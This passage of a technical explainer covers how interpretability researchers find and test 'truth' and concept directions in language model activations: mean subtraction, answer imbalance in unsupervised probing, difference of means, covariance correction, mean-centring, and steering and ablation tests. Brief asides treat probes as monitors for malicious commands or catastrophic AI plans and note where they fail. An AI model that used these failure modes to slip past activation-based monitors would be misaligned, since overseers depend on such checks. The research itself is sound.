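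Non-linear classifiers can detect differences that don't show up in the averages. If the "Yes" texts have projections of 3 and −3 and the "No" texts have 1 and −1, both averages are 0, but the squared projections are 9 for "Yes" and 1 for "No". *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) extends the theorem to classifiers that can multiply together up to N of the activation's numbers. These classifiers fail if the averages of all such products are also the same in every class. A classifier that can square numbers, for example, fails only if the groups have the same spread as well as the same average. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can stop every non-linear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data was produced.

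A chain of linear classifiers can also recover erased information. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves that a classifier with more than two output classes can reveal an erased concept through its predictions, in some cases completely. Under certain assumptions, this cannot happen with two classes. The searches for a truth direction discussed here have only two classes, true and false, so this is a smaller concern for them than for concept erasure in general.

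The guarantee also applies only to the texts used to compute the averages. On new texts, the averages will be slightly wrong, and a probe may be able to use the error. He and colleagues show that with LEACE, the squared difference between the class averages in new data is proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples, once all directions have been rescaled to equal variance. With 4,000 dimensions and 600 examples, this ratio is 6.7. The error is spread over thousands of directions and is tiny along most of them, but a probe that searches all directions can combine these errors. A test of whether the ending is gone should therefore use texts that were not used to compute the averages.

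Finally, an ending may act differently in different contexts. "Yes" might add one vector after a question about films and another after a sum. Subtracting the average then removes only what these vectors have in common and leaves the rest, as with the two templates. The theorem still holds because the remainders average to zero over the whole group, but the ending may still be easy to detect within the questions about films. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* therefore sorts pairs into clusters and subtracts averages within each one.

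### The cost of unbalanced answers

So far, "Yes" and "No" have each been correct for half of the questions. Suppose instead that "Yes" is correct for a share p of them. Then t̄ = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and the centred difference for question i is:

2(tᵢ − (2p − 1))d

This equals 4(1 − p)d if "Yes" is correct and −4pd if "No" is correct. Because tᵢ² is always 1, the variance of tᵢ is 1 − (2p − 1)², or 4p(1 − p). The factor of 2 in the difference multiplies this variance by 4, so the variance along d is 16p(1 − p) times the squared length of d. The table shows the results for a truth direction of length 1.

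| Share of correct answers that are "Yes" | Centred difference if "Yes" is correct | Centred difference if "No" is correct | Variance along truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 80% | 0.8 | −3.2 | 2.56 |
| 90% | 0.4 | −3.6 | 1.44 |
| 99% | 0.04 | −3.96 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | (no such questions) | 0 |

If most texts ending in "Yes" are true, their average contains some information about truth as well as about the ending, and subtracting the average removes both. If every text ending in "Yes" is true and every text ending in "No" is false, making the averages of the two groups equal also makes the averages of true and false texts equal. By the theorem of Belrose and colleagues, linear classifiers can then detect neither the ending nor truth.

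Lower variance makes truth harder to find without labels, because other features may now vary more. At 80%, 64% of the original variance is left, and at 90% only 36%. If a distractor is perpendicular to truth, varies independently of it, and has a variance of 2 in the differences, the top principal component will point to truth at 80% and to the distractor at 90%.

### When the signs flip

In this simple model, unbalanced answers weaken the truth contribution but never reverse it. As long as both answers occur, 4(1 − p) is positive and −4p is negative, so the sign of the difference still gives the correct answer. Real activations are less regular, since the language model may represent "Paris is in France" as true more strongly than an obscure fact, and this is enough to make signs flip.

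Let rᵢ be the strength with which the model represents truth for question i. The centred difference is then 2(tᵢrᵢ − m)d, where m is the average of tᵢrᵢ over all questions. Suppose three questions have the answer "Yes", with strengths of 2, 2 and 0.5, and one has the answer "No", with a strength of 0.5. The values of tᵢrᵢ are 2, 2, 0.5 and −0.5, and their average is 1, so the centred differences along d are 2, 2, −1 and −3. The third question now appears to have the answer "No", because its value of tᵢrᵢ was positive but below average. Noise can have the same effect. If 90% of the answers are "Yes" and every strength is 1, noise that lowers the centred difference along d by more than 0.4 makes a "Yes" question appear to have the answer "No".

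Angsten and Hays illustrate the problem by drawing such cases. In one, "Yes" is correct for a third of the questions and one pair flips, so even a probe that had found exactly the right direction would be only 66.7% accurate. In another, "Yes" is always correct, and they expect the methods of Burns and colleagues to do no better than chance (50%).

Having equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers doesn't always prevent flips. Suppose two questions with the answer "Yes" have strengths of 3 and 0.5, and two with the answer "No" both have strengths of 0.5. The average of tᵢrᵢ is then 0.625, and the second "Yes" question flips. To guarantee no flips, the total strength must be equal for the two answers. Equal numbers ensure this only if the model represents truth about as strongly for both.

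Flipped signs and a wrong direction are separate problems. Subtracting m shifts all the differences along d by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. If the direction is right, questions whose answer is "Yes" still have higher values than those whose answer is "No", and a different cutoff would separate them. AUC depends only on the order, so the shift affects accuracy but not AUC. If the size of the truth contribution varies between questions, some variance along d remains even when all the answers are "Yes". A search could then find the right direction but still assign the wrong answers.

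### Experiments with unbalanced answers

Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in all ten of their datasets, so the problem with unbalanced answers could not appear in their results. Their comparison method, which used the model's output probabilities, also assumed balanced answers. They set its cutoff so that it chose each answer half the time, which raised its accuracy by about 5%.

Angsten and Hays noticed the assumption while trying to replicate the study. Using some of the same models and datasets, they removed questions with one of the two answers until they reached a chosen imbalance. On IMDB, a set of positive and negative film reviews, CCS became considerably worse once the split reached 20/80. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the decline was smaller and became considerable only once the split reached 10/90. They found CCS surprisingly robust on some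 datasets.

These results fit the formula fairly well. At 30/70, truth keeps 84% of its variance, so a moderate imbalance should do little damage and a severe one much more. At a given imbalance, the formula gives the same loss of variance for every dataset, but the damage depends on which other features vary in the differences, which may be why imbalance hurt RTE less than IMDB.

On IMDB, both accuracy and AUC fell. A shifted cutoff could explain the lower accuracy but not the lower AUC, which suggests that CCS also found a worse direction. Leaving out questions can also make the training set smaller, but that is probably not the main reason for the drop, since CCS often does well with few pairs.

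Severe imbalance is likely in practice. Angsten and Hays give the example of asking whether an AI system's plan would be catastrophic for humanity, where one hopes the answer is almost always "No". Canavan and colleagues built two tests for such situations. One uses solutions to school maths problems and varies the share of correct solutions in the training data from 0% to 100%. In the other, the model has to recognise malicious sequences of computer commands after training on data in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences are safe. When 99% are safe, truth keeps only 4% of its variance, according to the formula.

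Besides imbalanced datasets, the researchers tested datasets with prominent distractors and datasets whose questions have no definite answer. No method performed reliably well on any of these three challenges, whether or not it used labels from easier tasks. The methods tested included CCS, the top principal component, and prompting-based methods, so mean subtraction is not the only source of difficulty.

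### Why labels would help

Using equal numbers of questions with each answer is the obvious remedy, but researchers have to know the answers to select the questions, and methods such as CCS exist for cases where nobody knows them. Angsten and Hays conclude that CCS, as tested by Burns and colleagues, may not be truly unsupervised (independent of labels). They call for improvements to the method but don't propose one.

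He and colleagues prove that the conflict is not specific to language models or to mean subtraction. They study the lists of numbers that vision models compute from images, and they want to hide a sensitive attribute while keeping the information needed for a task. If the two go together, linear methods cannot achieve all of the following:

- The averages are equal for people with and without the attribute.
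- These averages are also equal among images with the same correct answer to the task.
- The average still differs between images with different correct answers.

In the search for truth, the ending corresponds to the attribute and truth to the task. Suppose the correct answer is "Yes" for 90% of questions and the truth direction has length 1. After each ending's mean is subtracted, true texts lie at 0.2 along the truth direction if they end in "Yes" and at 1.8 if they end in "No". False texts lie at −1.8 and −0.2, respectively. The two endings now have equal overall averages, but the ending is still easy to detect among true texts alone.

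The most common texts are now the hardest to separate, because true "Yes" texts and false "No" texts are only 0.4 apart. He and colleagues derive a formula for this effect, assuming that scores follow bell curves of equal width. If a probe separates true from false texts with the same ending at an AUC of 0.95, the formula gives an AUC of about 0.63 for separating true "Yes" texts from false "No" texts.

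They found the same pattern in images. In 19,237 chest X-rays, they tried to hide whether a patient had a chest tube while keeping the information needed to diagnose a collapsed lung. Chest tubes and collapsed lungs were about as strongly associated as ending and truth would be if 89% of the correct answers were "Yes". After LEACE made the overall averages equal for patients with and without tubes, linear diagnosis was less accurate, and chest tubes could still be detected among patients with the same diagnosis. Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes differences between averages only within each diagnosis, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. Doing the same for contrast pairs would mean comparing "Yes" and "No" endings separately for true and false texts, which would again require labels.

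Canavan and colleagues tried using labels only for easier questions. They combined unsupervised methods with probes trained on simple labelled statements, and also combined the predictions of several unsupervised probes. Both approaches only partly addressed the three challenges.

Researchers can balance a question without labels if it offers two options, such as "Which is heavier, (A) a car or (B) a bicycle?" Shuffling the options at random makes "A" correct about half of the time. A question like "Is this sequence of commands malicious?" has no options to shuffle. Researchers could instead ask whether the commands are safe in half of the cases, but they would then have to subtract the same averages for both wordings, because separate averages would bring back the imbalance within each wording. Shared averages would still leave behind any difference in the effect of "Yes" between the two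 wordings.

One can also compute the averages from other questions in the same template, whose answers are known and balanced, and subtract them from the activations for the questions of interest. In the simple model, this removes the endings and leaves truth intact at any value of p. The other questions may have a different average content, but this affects both texts in a pair equally and cancels in the difference. The method assumes that "Yes" and "No" add the same vectors in both sets of questions. This assumption is least certain when the labelled questions are easy and the questions of interest are too hard for people to answer.

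## Taking the difference between two averages

When researchers know which texts have a feature and which don't, they can find a direction without training a probe. They average the activations of each group and subtract one average from the other.

### The calculation

For a set of true and false statements, the difference of means takes four steps:

1. Run the model on every statement and record the activation at one chosen token and layer.
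2. Average the activations of the true statements to get μ₊.
3. Average the activations of the false statements to get μ₋.
4. Subtract to get δ = μ₊ − μ₋.

The vector δ points from the average activation for false statements to the average activation for true ones. Its length doesn't matter for comparing directions but is useful for steering, because adding δ to the first average gives exactly the second. To classify a new statement, one projects its activation onto δ and compares the result with a cutoff, such as the midpoint between the projections of the two averages.

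As mentioned earlier, the result for n matched pairs equals the average of the differences within the pairs. This is because the order of adding and subtracting doesn't matter:

(1/n) Σ(xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻) = (1/n) Σxᵢ⁺ − (1/n) Σxᵢ⁻ = μ₊ − μ₋

In the earlier example about the Sun and Paris, the difference within each pair was (0, 2). If we mix up the pairs, the differences become (4, 1) and (−4, 3). Their average is still (0, 2), but their top principal component would change.

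Labels do not make balance unnecessary. Suppose again that "Yes" is the correct answer to a share p of the questions, that the endings add s_yes and s_no, and that truth adds d to true texts and −d to false ones. Without mean subtraction, the difference between the averages of true and false texts is:

δ = 2d + (2p − 1)(s_yes − s_no)

At p = 0.5, δ contains only the truth component. At p = 0.9, the numbers from the earlier example give δ = (4.8, 2, 0), where the first component represents the ending and the second represents truth. Most of this "truth direction" would therefore be the difference between "Yes" and "No". With labels, this is easy to fix by computing the difference between true and false texts separately for each ending and averaging the two results. The average is 2d at any balance, as long as both answers occur.

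### Using the model's own answers as labels

The labels can come from the model's own answers instead of from people. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, grouped texts this way because they wanted to study the model's judgements. Their texts were syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. A syllogism is valid if its conclusion follows from the premises, and they called the conclusion plausible if it is true in the real world. "All canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid but has an implausible conclusion.

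The validity and plausibility directions had average cosine similarities of 0.53 to 0.64, depending on the model and prompt. The validity direction's similarities with directions from two control tasks ranged from −0.17 to 0.13.

Some of the overlap could come from how the arguments were grouped. When Qwen2.5-32B answered without first writing out its reasoning, it accepted every valid argument with a plausible conclusion but only 61% of valid arguments with an implausible one. It also accepted 32.5% of invalid arguments with a plausible conclusion, but only 2% of those with an implausible one. If all four kinds of argument were equally common, 68% of the arguments it accepted would have plausible conclusions, compared with 33% of those it rejected. The difference of means for validity would then partly reflect plausibility, just as a truth direction computed from unbalanced data partly reflects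 the ending.

This probably isn't the whole explanation. Step-by-step reasoning almost eliminated the influence of plausibility on the answers of another model, Qwen3-14B, so its groups must have been close to balanced, but the overlap was still above 0.5.

### Moving between classes and separating them

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem distinguish two vectors that a search could look for. Adding a multiple of the translation direction, t, moves an activation from one class to the other, so matched pairs satisfy xᵢ⁺ = xᵢ⁻ + αᵢt, where αᵢ can differ between pairs. The separating direction, n, is perpendicular to the plane that divides the two classes, so n · xᵢ⁺ and n · xᵢ⁻ have opposite signs.

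These vectors can differ. Suppose truth adds (1, 0) to true statements and (−1, 0) to false ones, while another feature adds u(1, 1), where u varies from statement to statement. The activations are:

x = ±(1, 0) + u(1, 1)

If u has the same average in both groups, the difference of means is (2, 0), so t points along (1, 0). But (1, 0) is not the best direction for classification.

| Statement | u | Activation | Dot product with (1, 0) | Dot product with (1, −1) |
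|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2 | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| False | 2 | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| True | −2 | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
| False | −2 | (−3, −2) | −3 | −1 |

With a cutoff at zero, (1, 0) misclassifies two of the four statements. The direction (1, −1) classifies all four correctly for any value of u, because it is perpendicular to (1, 1).

For editing, (1, −1) is a worse choice than δ. Adding δ to the false statement at (1, 2) gives its true counterpart at (3, 2). Adding (1, −1) gives (2, 1), which a probe that uses (1, −1) would classify as true. But (2, 1) equals (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1), so the edit has also reduced u from 2 to 1. If u measures sentiment, the edit has changed the sentiment as well as the truth.

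The same contrast appears when each direction is deleted from the activations. Deleting the component along (1, 0) turns every activation into (0, u), which contains no information about truth. Deleting the component along (1, −1) leaves the two groups with averages of (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), so truth is still partly readable.

Garg and colleagues draw this distinction between the direction a feature adds and the best direction for reading it. Matched pairs can reveal both. In the example, the two activations in a pair always differ by (2, 0), which gives t. Their sum is 2u(1, 1), which is perpendicular to n. Schouten and Bloem show that this works in general for centred activations in the ideal case, where the texts in a pair differ only in the intended feature. If the other features are perpendicular to t, the two directions are the same.

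### Correcting for other features

Labelled groups without pairs can also provide the separating direction. We subtract from each activation the average of its own group, which leaves only the variation within the groups. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of this matrix gives:

n = Σ⁻¹δ

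This method, linear discriminant analysis, goes back to the statistician R. A. Fisher in 1936.

To see how it works, suppose u has variance 1 and we add independent noise with variance 0.1 to both numbers in each activation. (Without noise, each group would lie on a line, and Σ would have no inverse.) The groups now have a variance of 2.1 along (1, 1) and only 0.1 along (1, −1). The difference of means, (2, 0), is the sum of (1, 1) and (1, −1). Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides each part by the variance along it:

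(1, 1)/2.1 + (1, −1)/0.1 ≈ (0.48, 0.48) + (10, −10) = (10.48, −9.52)

The result points almost exactly along (1, −1). If u and the noise are normally distributed, accuracy rises from 83% with the uncorrected direction to 99% with the corrected one.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use both versions for a classifier they call the mass-mean probe. With θ for the difference of means and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability, the two formulas for a centred activation x are:

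p(x) = σ(θᵀx)

p(x) = σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x)

Here θᵀx is the dot product of θ and x. Marks and Tegmark use the second formula only for new statements from the same dataset. They use the first for other datasets, because Σ describes how features vary in the training texts and may be wrong for those datasets. For example, if the other feature added u(1, −1) instead of u(1, 1) in a new dataset, then relative to truth, the direction (1, −1) would pick up that feature twice as strongly as (1, 0) does.

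The correction also requires a good estimate of Σ, which is hard to get in thousands of dimensions. With 600 texts and 4,000 dimensions, the sampled activations don't vary at all along most directions, so the estimated Σ has no inverse. A common remedy is to add a constant to the variance along every direction. In the two-dimensional example, adding 10 changes the variances to 12.1 and 10.1, and the corrected direction becomes roughly (1, −0.09). A larger constant brings the result closer to the plain difference of means.

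### Comparison with logistic regression

Most probes use logistic regression, which fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that σ(w · x + b) is high for true statements and low for false ones. The weight vector serves as the direction.

In one ideal case, logistic regression gives the same direction as the corrected difference of means. Suppose both groups are equally large, follow multidimensional bell curves with the same covariance Σ, and have averages δ/2 and −δ/2. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the odds that x is true is:

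−½(x − δ/2)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − δ/2) + ½(x + δ/2)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x + δ/2) = δᵀΣ⁻¹x

The quadratic terms cancel, so the correct probability is exactly σ(δᵀΣ⁻¹x). With unlimited data, logistic regression would find the weights Σ⁻¹δ, so its direction would be n, even if the researcher is looking for t.

If a plane separates the two groups of training texts, as is common when there are more dimensions than texts, logistic regression without a penalty on large weights moves towards the plane that leaves the widest gap between them. In the example without noise, this gives the direction (1, −1) if u varies enough. Marks and Tegmark see this as a weakness for anyone who wants to know how the model represents truth, because the weights partly serve to cancel another feature.

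In experiments with Llama 2 models, the mass-mean probe was less accurate than logistic regression on new datasets in the smallest model, but about as accurate in the larger ones. Adding its directions to the activations also usually changed the output more than adding those found by logistic regression.

### A guarantee for editing

In a 2023 post for the research group EleutherAI, Belrose proves that the difference of means is also the best worst-case choice for editing when the labels don't match the model's own concept. The labels may contain human misconceptions, for instance, or the model may use a concept that is only correlated with truth.

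Suppose the model computes its judgement as η(x) = β · x + α, with β unknown. Adding a unit vector v to the activation with strength a changes this judgement by a(β · v), so we want β · v to be positive. The proof assumes only that η predicts our labels with a lower loss than any constant guess. The loss must be convex, and it must not increase when the prediction rises for a true statement or falls for a false one. Cross-entropy meets both conditions.

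We first show that β · δ must be positive. If it were zero or negative, the average judgement for true statements would be no higher than the average for false ones. We could then replace each judgement with its group's average without increasing the loss, by the same convexity argument as in the concept-erasure theorem. Replacing both group averages with the overall average would not increase the loss either, because it would not lower any judgement of a true statement or raise any judgement of a false one. Every statement would then have the same judgement, so η would be no better than a constant guess, which contradicts the assumption.

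Conversely, any β with a positive dot product with δ can meet the assumption, given a suitable scale and constant, so we cannot use the labels to rule any of them out. If we edit along a direction other than δ, the judgement will move the wrong way for some of these β. For example, if δ = (2, 0) and β = (1, 3), adding δ raises the judgement by 2, but adding (1, −1) changes it by 1 − 3 = −2, so an edit meant to make a statement seem truer makes it seem less true.

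The guarantee covers only the sign of the change, not its size. If β were (0.01, 3), adding δ would change the judgement by only 0.02. The argument is also deliberately pessimistic. In the worked example, a model with β = (1, 3) would judge statements mostly by u. A researcher with evidence that the model judges truth accurately could rule out that β, and other directions might then do better. The proof also doesn't cover side effects, so a difference of means that includes the ending would still satisfy the guarantee.

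A later EleutherAI post gives a similar result for erasing a concept. Neither result explains why the difference of means often classifies texts well in new settings, which the first post leaves open.

### Concepts without an opposite

Politeness has a natural opposite, so one can subtract the average activation for impolite replies from the average for polite ones. The opposite of a fantasy story is less clear.

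Using the average activation of fantasy stories on its own doesn't work well, because activations are not centred on zero. They share a large offset whatever the text is about. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write each activation in the target texts as:

xᵢ = αᵢf + b + vᵢ

Here f is the concept's direction, αᵢ is its strength in the text, b is the offset, and vᵢ is everything particular to that text. If the vᵢ average out to zero, the average over many target texts is αf + b, where α is the average strength. The average over a broad sample of training text is approximately b, so subtracting it leaves the concept:

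αf ≈ μ_target − μ_training

This is mean-centring. It is still a difference between two averages, but ordinary text takes the place of the opposite.

Jorgensen and colleagues compared vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories in GPT-2 XL by listing the tokens whose vectors had the largest dot products with each genre's vector. Without centring, all three genres had the same top five tokens: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After centring, the lists included "enchanted" and "magical" for fantasy, "interstellar" for science fiction and "victorious" for sports.

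Centring also improved vectors meant to make a model perform a task, such as answering "England:" with its capital. At one layer of GPT-J, average accuracy on six tasks rose from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from two tasks, naming capitals and translating into French. Centring did not help at every layer.

The formula assumes that the target texts share only one thing that ordinary text lacks. Sports stories break this assumption because they are stories as well as being about sports. In *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, ojorgensen (2023) therefore subtracted the average for stories of different genres instead of the average for ordinary text. This changed the top tokens for sports from words such as "swirling", "flames" and "longing" to words such as "cheering", "spectators", "scoreboard" and "Wembley". The post acknowledges that these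 lists are only anecdotal evidence, but they illustrate how the baseline determines which features remain after subtraction.

Subtracting an opposite concept can also add an unwanted component to the direction. If love and hate have separate directions, subtracting an activation for "hate" from one for "love" gives "more love" plus "less hate". Subtracting a neutral average gives only "more love".

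### Vectors for words and emotions

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used several kinds of baseline in its research. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tests whether Claude can report on vectors added to its activations. In one example, the vector for "all caps" is the activation for a prompt containing capitalised text minus the activation for a control prompt. Because this method doesn't average over different wordings, the vector also includes any other difference between the two prompts.

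*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) compares nouns such as "Dust" and "Trumpets" with a large set of baseline words. This suits words that have no opposite, because many unrelated words can provide a more neutral comparison than any single word.

When a study covers many emotions, the other emotions can serve as the baseline for each one. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's summary, they listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud", and had the model write short stories in which characters experience each emotion. They then ran the stories through the model and recorded its activations.

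Dejan AI's *Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models*, an outside replication with a Gemma model, used 1,000 stories for each emotion and describes the calculation in detail:

1. Average the activations over the tokens of each story, starting at token 50, and then over all stories about the same emotion.
2. Subtract the average of all 171 emotion averages from each one.
3. Find the top principal components of the activations for 1,200 neutral dialogues, taking enough of them to explain 50% of the variance, and remove these components from every emotion vector.

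The second step generalises the difference of means. For K concepts with averages μ₁ to μ_K, the vector for concept k is:

v_k = μ_k − (μ₁ + … + μ_K)/K

With two concepts, v₁ is (μ₁ − μ₂)/2, half the difference of means. With 171 concepts, subtracting the baseline removes what all the stories share, such as being short stories about feelings, and no single emotion has much influence on the baseline. But if the list contained many words for sadness, the baseline would shift towards sadness, and the vector for a less emotional word such as "calm" would partly mean "not sad".

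The third step is meant to remove variation unrelated to emotion. It resembles the covariance correction, except that it deletes the directions with the most variation instead of shrinking them. It can therefore turn a translation direction into a separating direction. If neutral texts vary mainly along (1, 1), deleting that component from (2, 0) leaves (1, −1), which is n in the worked example. The resulting vector may detect an emotion more accurately, but adding it to the activations may also change other features. The step can also remove part of the emotion signal if neutral texts vary along the same directions.

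### Which method gives more stable directions?

Said and colleagues also used their sentiment messages to compare the difference of means with logistic regression. For each method, they measured the agreement between directions computed from two halves of the topics, this time averaging over twenty splits. For English messages in the smallest Gemma model, read at the last token, the agreement was 0.858 for the difference of means and 0.516 for the logistic regression weights.

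| Language | Agreement for the difference of means | Agreement for probe weights |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.741 to 0.877 | 0.397 to 0.676 |
| Hausa | 0.590 to 0.764 | 0.148 to 0.332 |
| Yoruba | 0.105 to 0.432 | −0.016 to 0.180 |

*Ranges across the four models, for texts by native writers and activations of the last token.*

The difference of means was more stable in all 23 comparisons that met the study's rule on sentence length, including those that averaged activations over all tokens. In 17 of the 23, the 95% interval for the gap between the methods excluded zero.

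One likely reason is that each half contained only about 30 pairs. In a space with many more dimensions than texts, many planes can separate pleased from annoyed messages, and the one logistic regression fits depends on the sample. The difference of means requires estimating only two averages. Said and colleagues suggest that different boundaries may classify equally well, but they did not test this explanation.

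The choice of layers favours the difference of means in this comparison. The researchers chose each layer because differences of means agreed well there on other topics, and they did not repeat the analysis with layers chosen for stable probe weights. They also used only one setting for the penalty on large weights. The size of the gap may therefore be different for other probes.

More pairs should make the difference of means even more stable. If each half gives the true difference plus independent error, and the squared length of the error is inversely proportional to the number of pairs, then r/(1 − r), where r is the agreement between the halves, is proportional to the number of pairs. Doubling the pairs would raise an agreement of 0.5 to 0.67. By this rule, Yoruba in the smallest Gemma model, at 0.105, would need about 50 times as many pairs to match English, or roughly 1,500 in each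 half. The true number could be quite different, because pairs about the same topic are not independent.

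## Testing a direction by changing activations

A direction can separate two classes perfectly and still have no effect on the model's output. Suppose true statements have activations of the form (1, u) and false ones (−1, u), where u varies from statement to statement, and the later layers use only the second number. A probe that reads the first number would classify every statement correctly, even though changing that number would not affect the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) argues more generally that a probe's success does not show that the model uses the information. To test whether it does, researchers change activations along the direction and see what happens to the output.

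### Adding and removing a direction

Steering adds a multiple of the direction v to an activation x while the model runs:

x′ = x + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. Removal, often called ablation, deletes the activation's component along the direction. With v̂ for the unit vector that points the same way as v, the formula is:

x′ = x − (x · v̂)v̂

For example, the activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2 on the direction (0.6, 0.8). Adding 3 times this direction gives (3.8, 3.4), whose projection is 5. Removing the component along this direction gives (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is 0.

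Steering tests whether adding the direction to the activations is enough to change the output, while removal tests whether the output depends on it. The results can differ. If the model stores the same information along two directions, removing one of them may change nothing, even though steering along it works. Strong steering can also push activations to values that never occur in ordinary text, so a change in the output doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction.

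Removal can produce unusual activations too. Because all activations share a large offset, the projection might range from 8 to 12 in ordinary text, and 0 would then be an extreme value. Researchers can avoid this by setting the projection to its average instead, with μ for the average activation:

x′ = x − ((x − μ) · v̂)v̂

The same α can be a small change in one model and a huge one in another. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore divides the length of the added vector by r, the typical length of an activation at that layer:

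η = |α| ‖v‖ / r

Another option is to match the size of a naturally occurring change in activations. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) rescales a steering vector to the size of the difference between the model's activations for correct and shuffled prompts.

Removing a direction can reveal that it does not affect a behavior it predicts. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looked for directions linked to a model abandoning its answer and tested them by removal in three models. Removing the direction that separated the cases best, with a score of 0.778, reduced the rate of flipped answers by 4.8 percentage points. Removing directions with scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, although even the weaker one predicted flips significantly better than chance. Three models are too few to set a threshold score,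 but the result shows that statistically significant prediction is not enough to establish that a direction affects behavior.

### What to compare the effect with

Almost any large change to the activations will affect the output, so researchers need to know what other changes of the same size would do. The simplest control is a random vector of the same length, but it is weak because real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random vector mostly doesn't reflect this. A stricter control is a vector computed from the same activations with the labels shuffled, which removes the link to the concept. Raj used both controls, as well as vectors that changed the output on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector did. The steering vectors had substantially larger effects than all three controls.

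A steering vector can also change a behaviour by damaging the model. Raj tested this with seven behaviours, including sycophancy, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, he chose a layer and then the strength that had the largest effect while keeping the loss of accuracy on three general tests within a limit. He then repeated the measurements on new questions with the same settings. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the settings still changed the behaviour as intended and stayed within the limit. The share was 72.7% with a limit of 3 points and 76.8% with a limit of 5. Some of the failures at the strictest limit may be due to chance, because the whole confidence interval for the loss had to stay within the limit.

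Fluency needs its own check, since a model that repeats one relevant word can score well on a count of relevant words. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a comparison by Wu and colleagues found that, with every method tested, stronger steering made models worse at following instructions. At early layers, the intended concept also became less noticeable past a certain steering strength.

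### From average effects to individual cases

The early experiments on mean-centring used fewer controls. Jorgensen and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the first halves of toxic comments and scored its continuations with separate sentiment and toxicity classifiers. A mean-centred vector from loving texts made the continuations more positive and less toxic than the same vector without centring did. It also did better than the activation for "Love" minus the activation for "Hate". A vector from non-toxic comments lowered toxicity without making the text much more positive.

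In a second experiment, they cut fantasy, science fiction and sports stories in half and steered the continuations towards another genre. The continuations used more words typical of the new genre and fewer typical of the old one. In an example from Llama 2 7B, a story about a boy playing football turned into one about a magical fairy in the garden.

Together with the higher accuracy on tasks such as naming capitals, these results are good evidence that removing the shared offset makes steering more effective. But the toxicity test had no random vector for comparison, and counts of genre words don't measure whether a story still makes sense. The main results were also averages, which can hide many cases where steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

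Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual cases. They used Contrastive Activation Addition, which steers with the difference of means, on 40 multiple-choice datasets in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that showed the behaviour:

m = logit(y₊) − logit(y₋)

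A logit is the score a model gives a token before turning the scores into probabilities. Tan and colleagues varied α from −1.5 to 1.5 and defined steerability as the slope of a line fitted to m against α. If m rises steadily from −1 to 2 over this range, the steerability is 1. If the slope is negative, the vector has the opposite of the intended effect.

On several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions, about what chance would produce. Part of the variation came from the answer format. The researchers had randomised whether "A" or "B" stood for the behaviour, so the letters should have cancelled in the vector. Even so, steering worked better towards "A" on some datasets and towards "B" on others. A surface feature can therefore influence how well steering works even when balanced texts keep it out of the direction.

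The vectors generally still worked when the researchers added new instructions to the prompt, though less well. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This limits their usefulness, since people mostly want to steer models towards behaviour the models don't already show.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) examined 36 such datasets in Llama 2 7B. Steering moved about a third of all answers the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. It worked better when the differences within pairs pointed in similar directions and when the two groups of activations overlapped less along the difference of means. Researchers can check both conditions before steering. Vectors from different prompt designs had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 but performed about equally well,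 so successful steering doesn't identify a single correct direction.

Even a large effect may not be the intended one. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) computed vectors from prompts in which "A" meant that an action was taboo, "B" that it was normal and "C" that it was expected. They then changed what the letters meant. After one such change, a vector that acted on meaning should have favoured different letters, but the vectors increased the preference for the original letters by 3.00 on a logarithmic scale and reduced the preference for the intended meaning by 0.33. These are averages over four models, after subtracting the effects of random vectors of equal length. A test with only the original letters could not have detected this problem. On another dataset about social norms, the vectors followed meaning more than letters.

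### Perfect detection without control

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The model made up an answer about 70% of the time. Yet from layer 5 onwards, probes separated 50 such questions from 50 matched questions about real things with an AUC of 1, each question scored by a probe not trained on it. The difference of means also separated them perfectly. But when the researchers added this difference to the activations, the model made up answers more often.

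This doesn't contradict the previous section's guarantee for editing, because the proof assumes that the model computes its judgement as a linear function of the edited activation. The decision whether to answer evidently isn't a linear function of that activation here.

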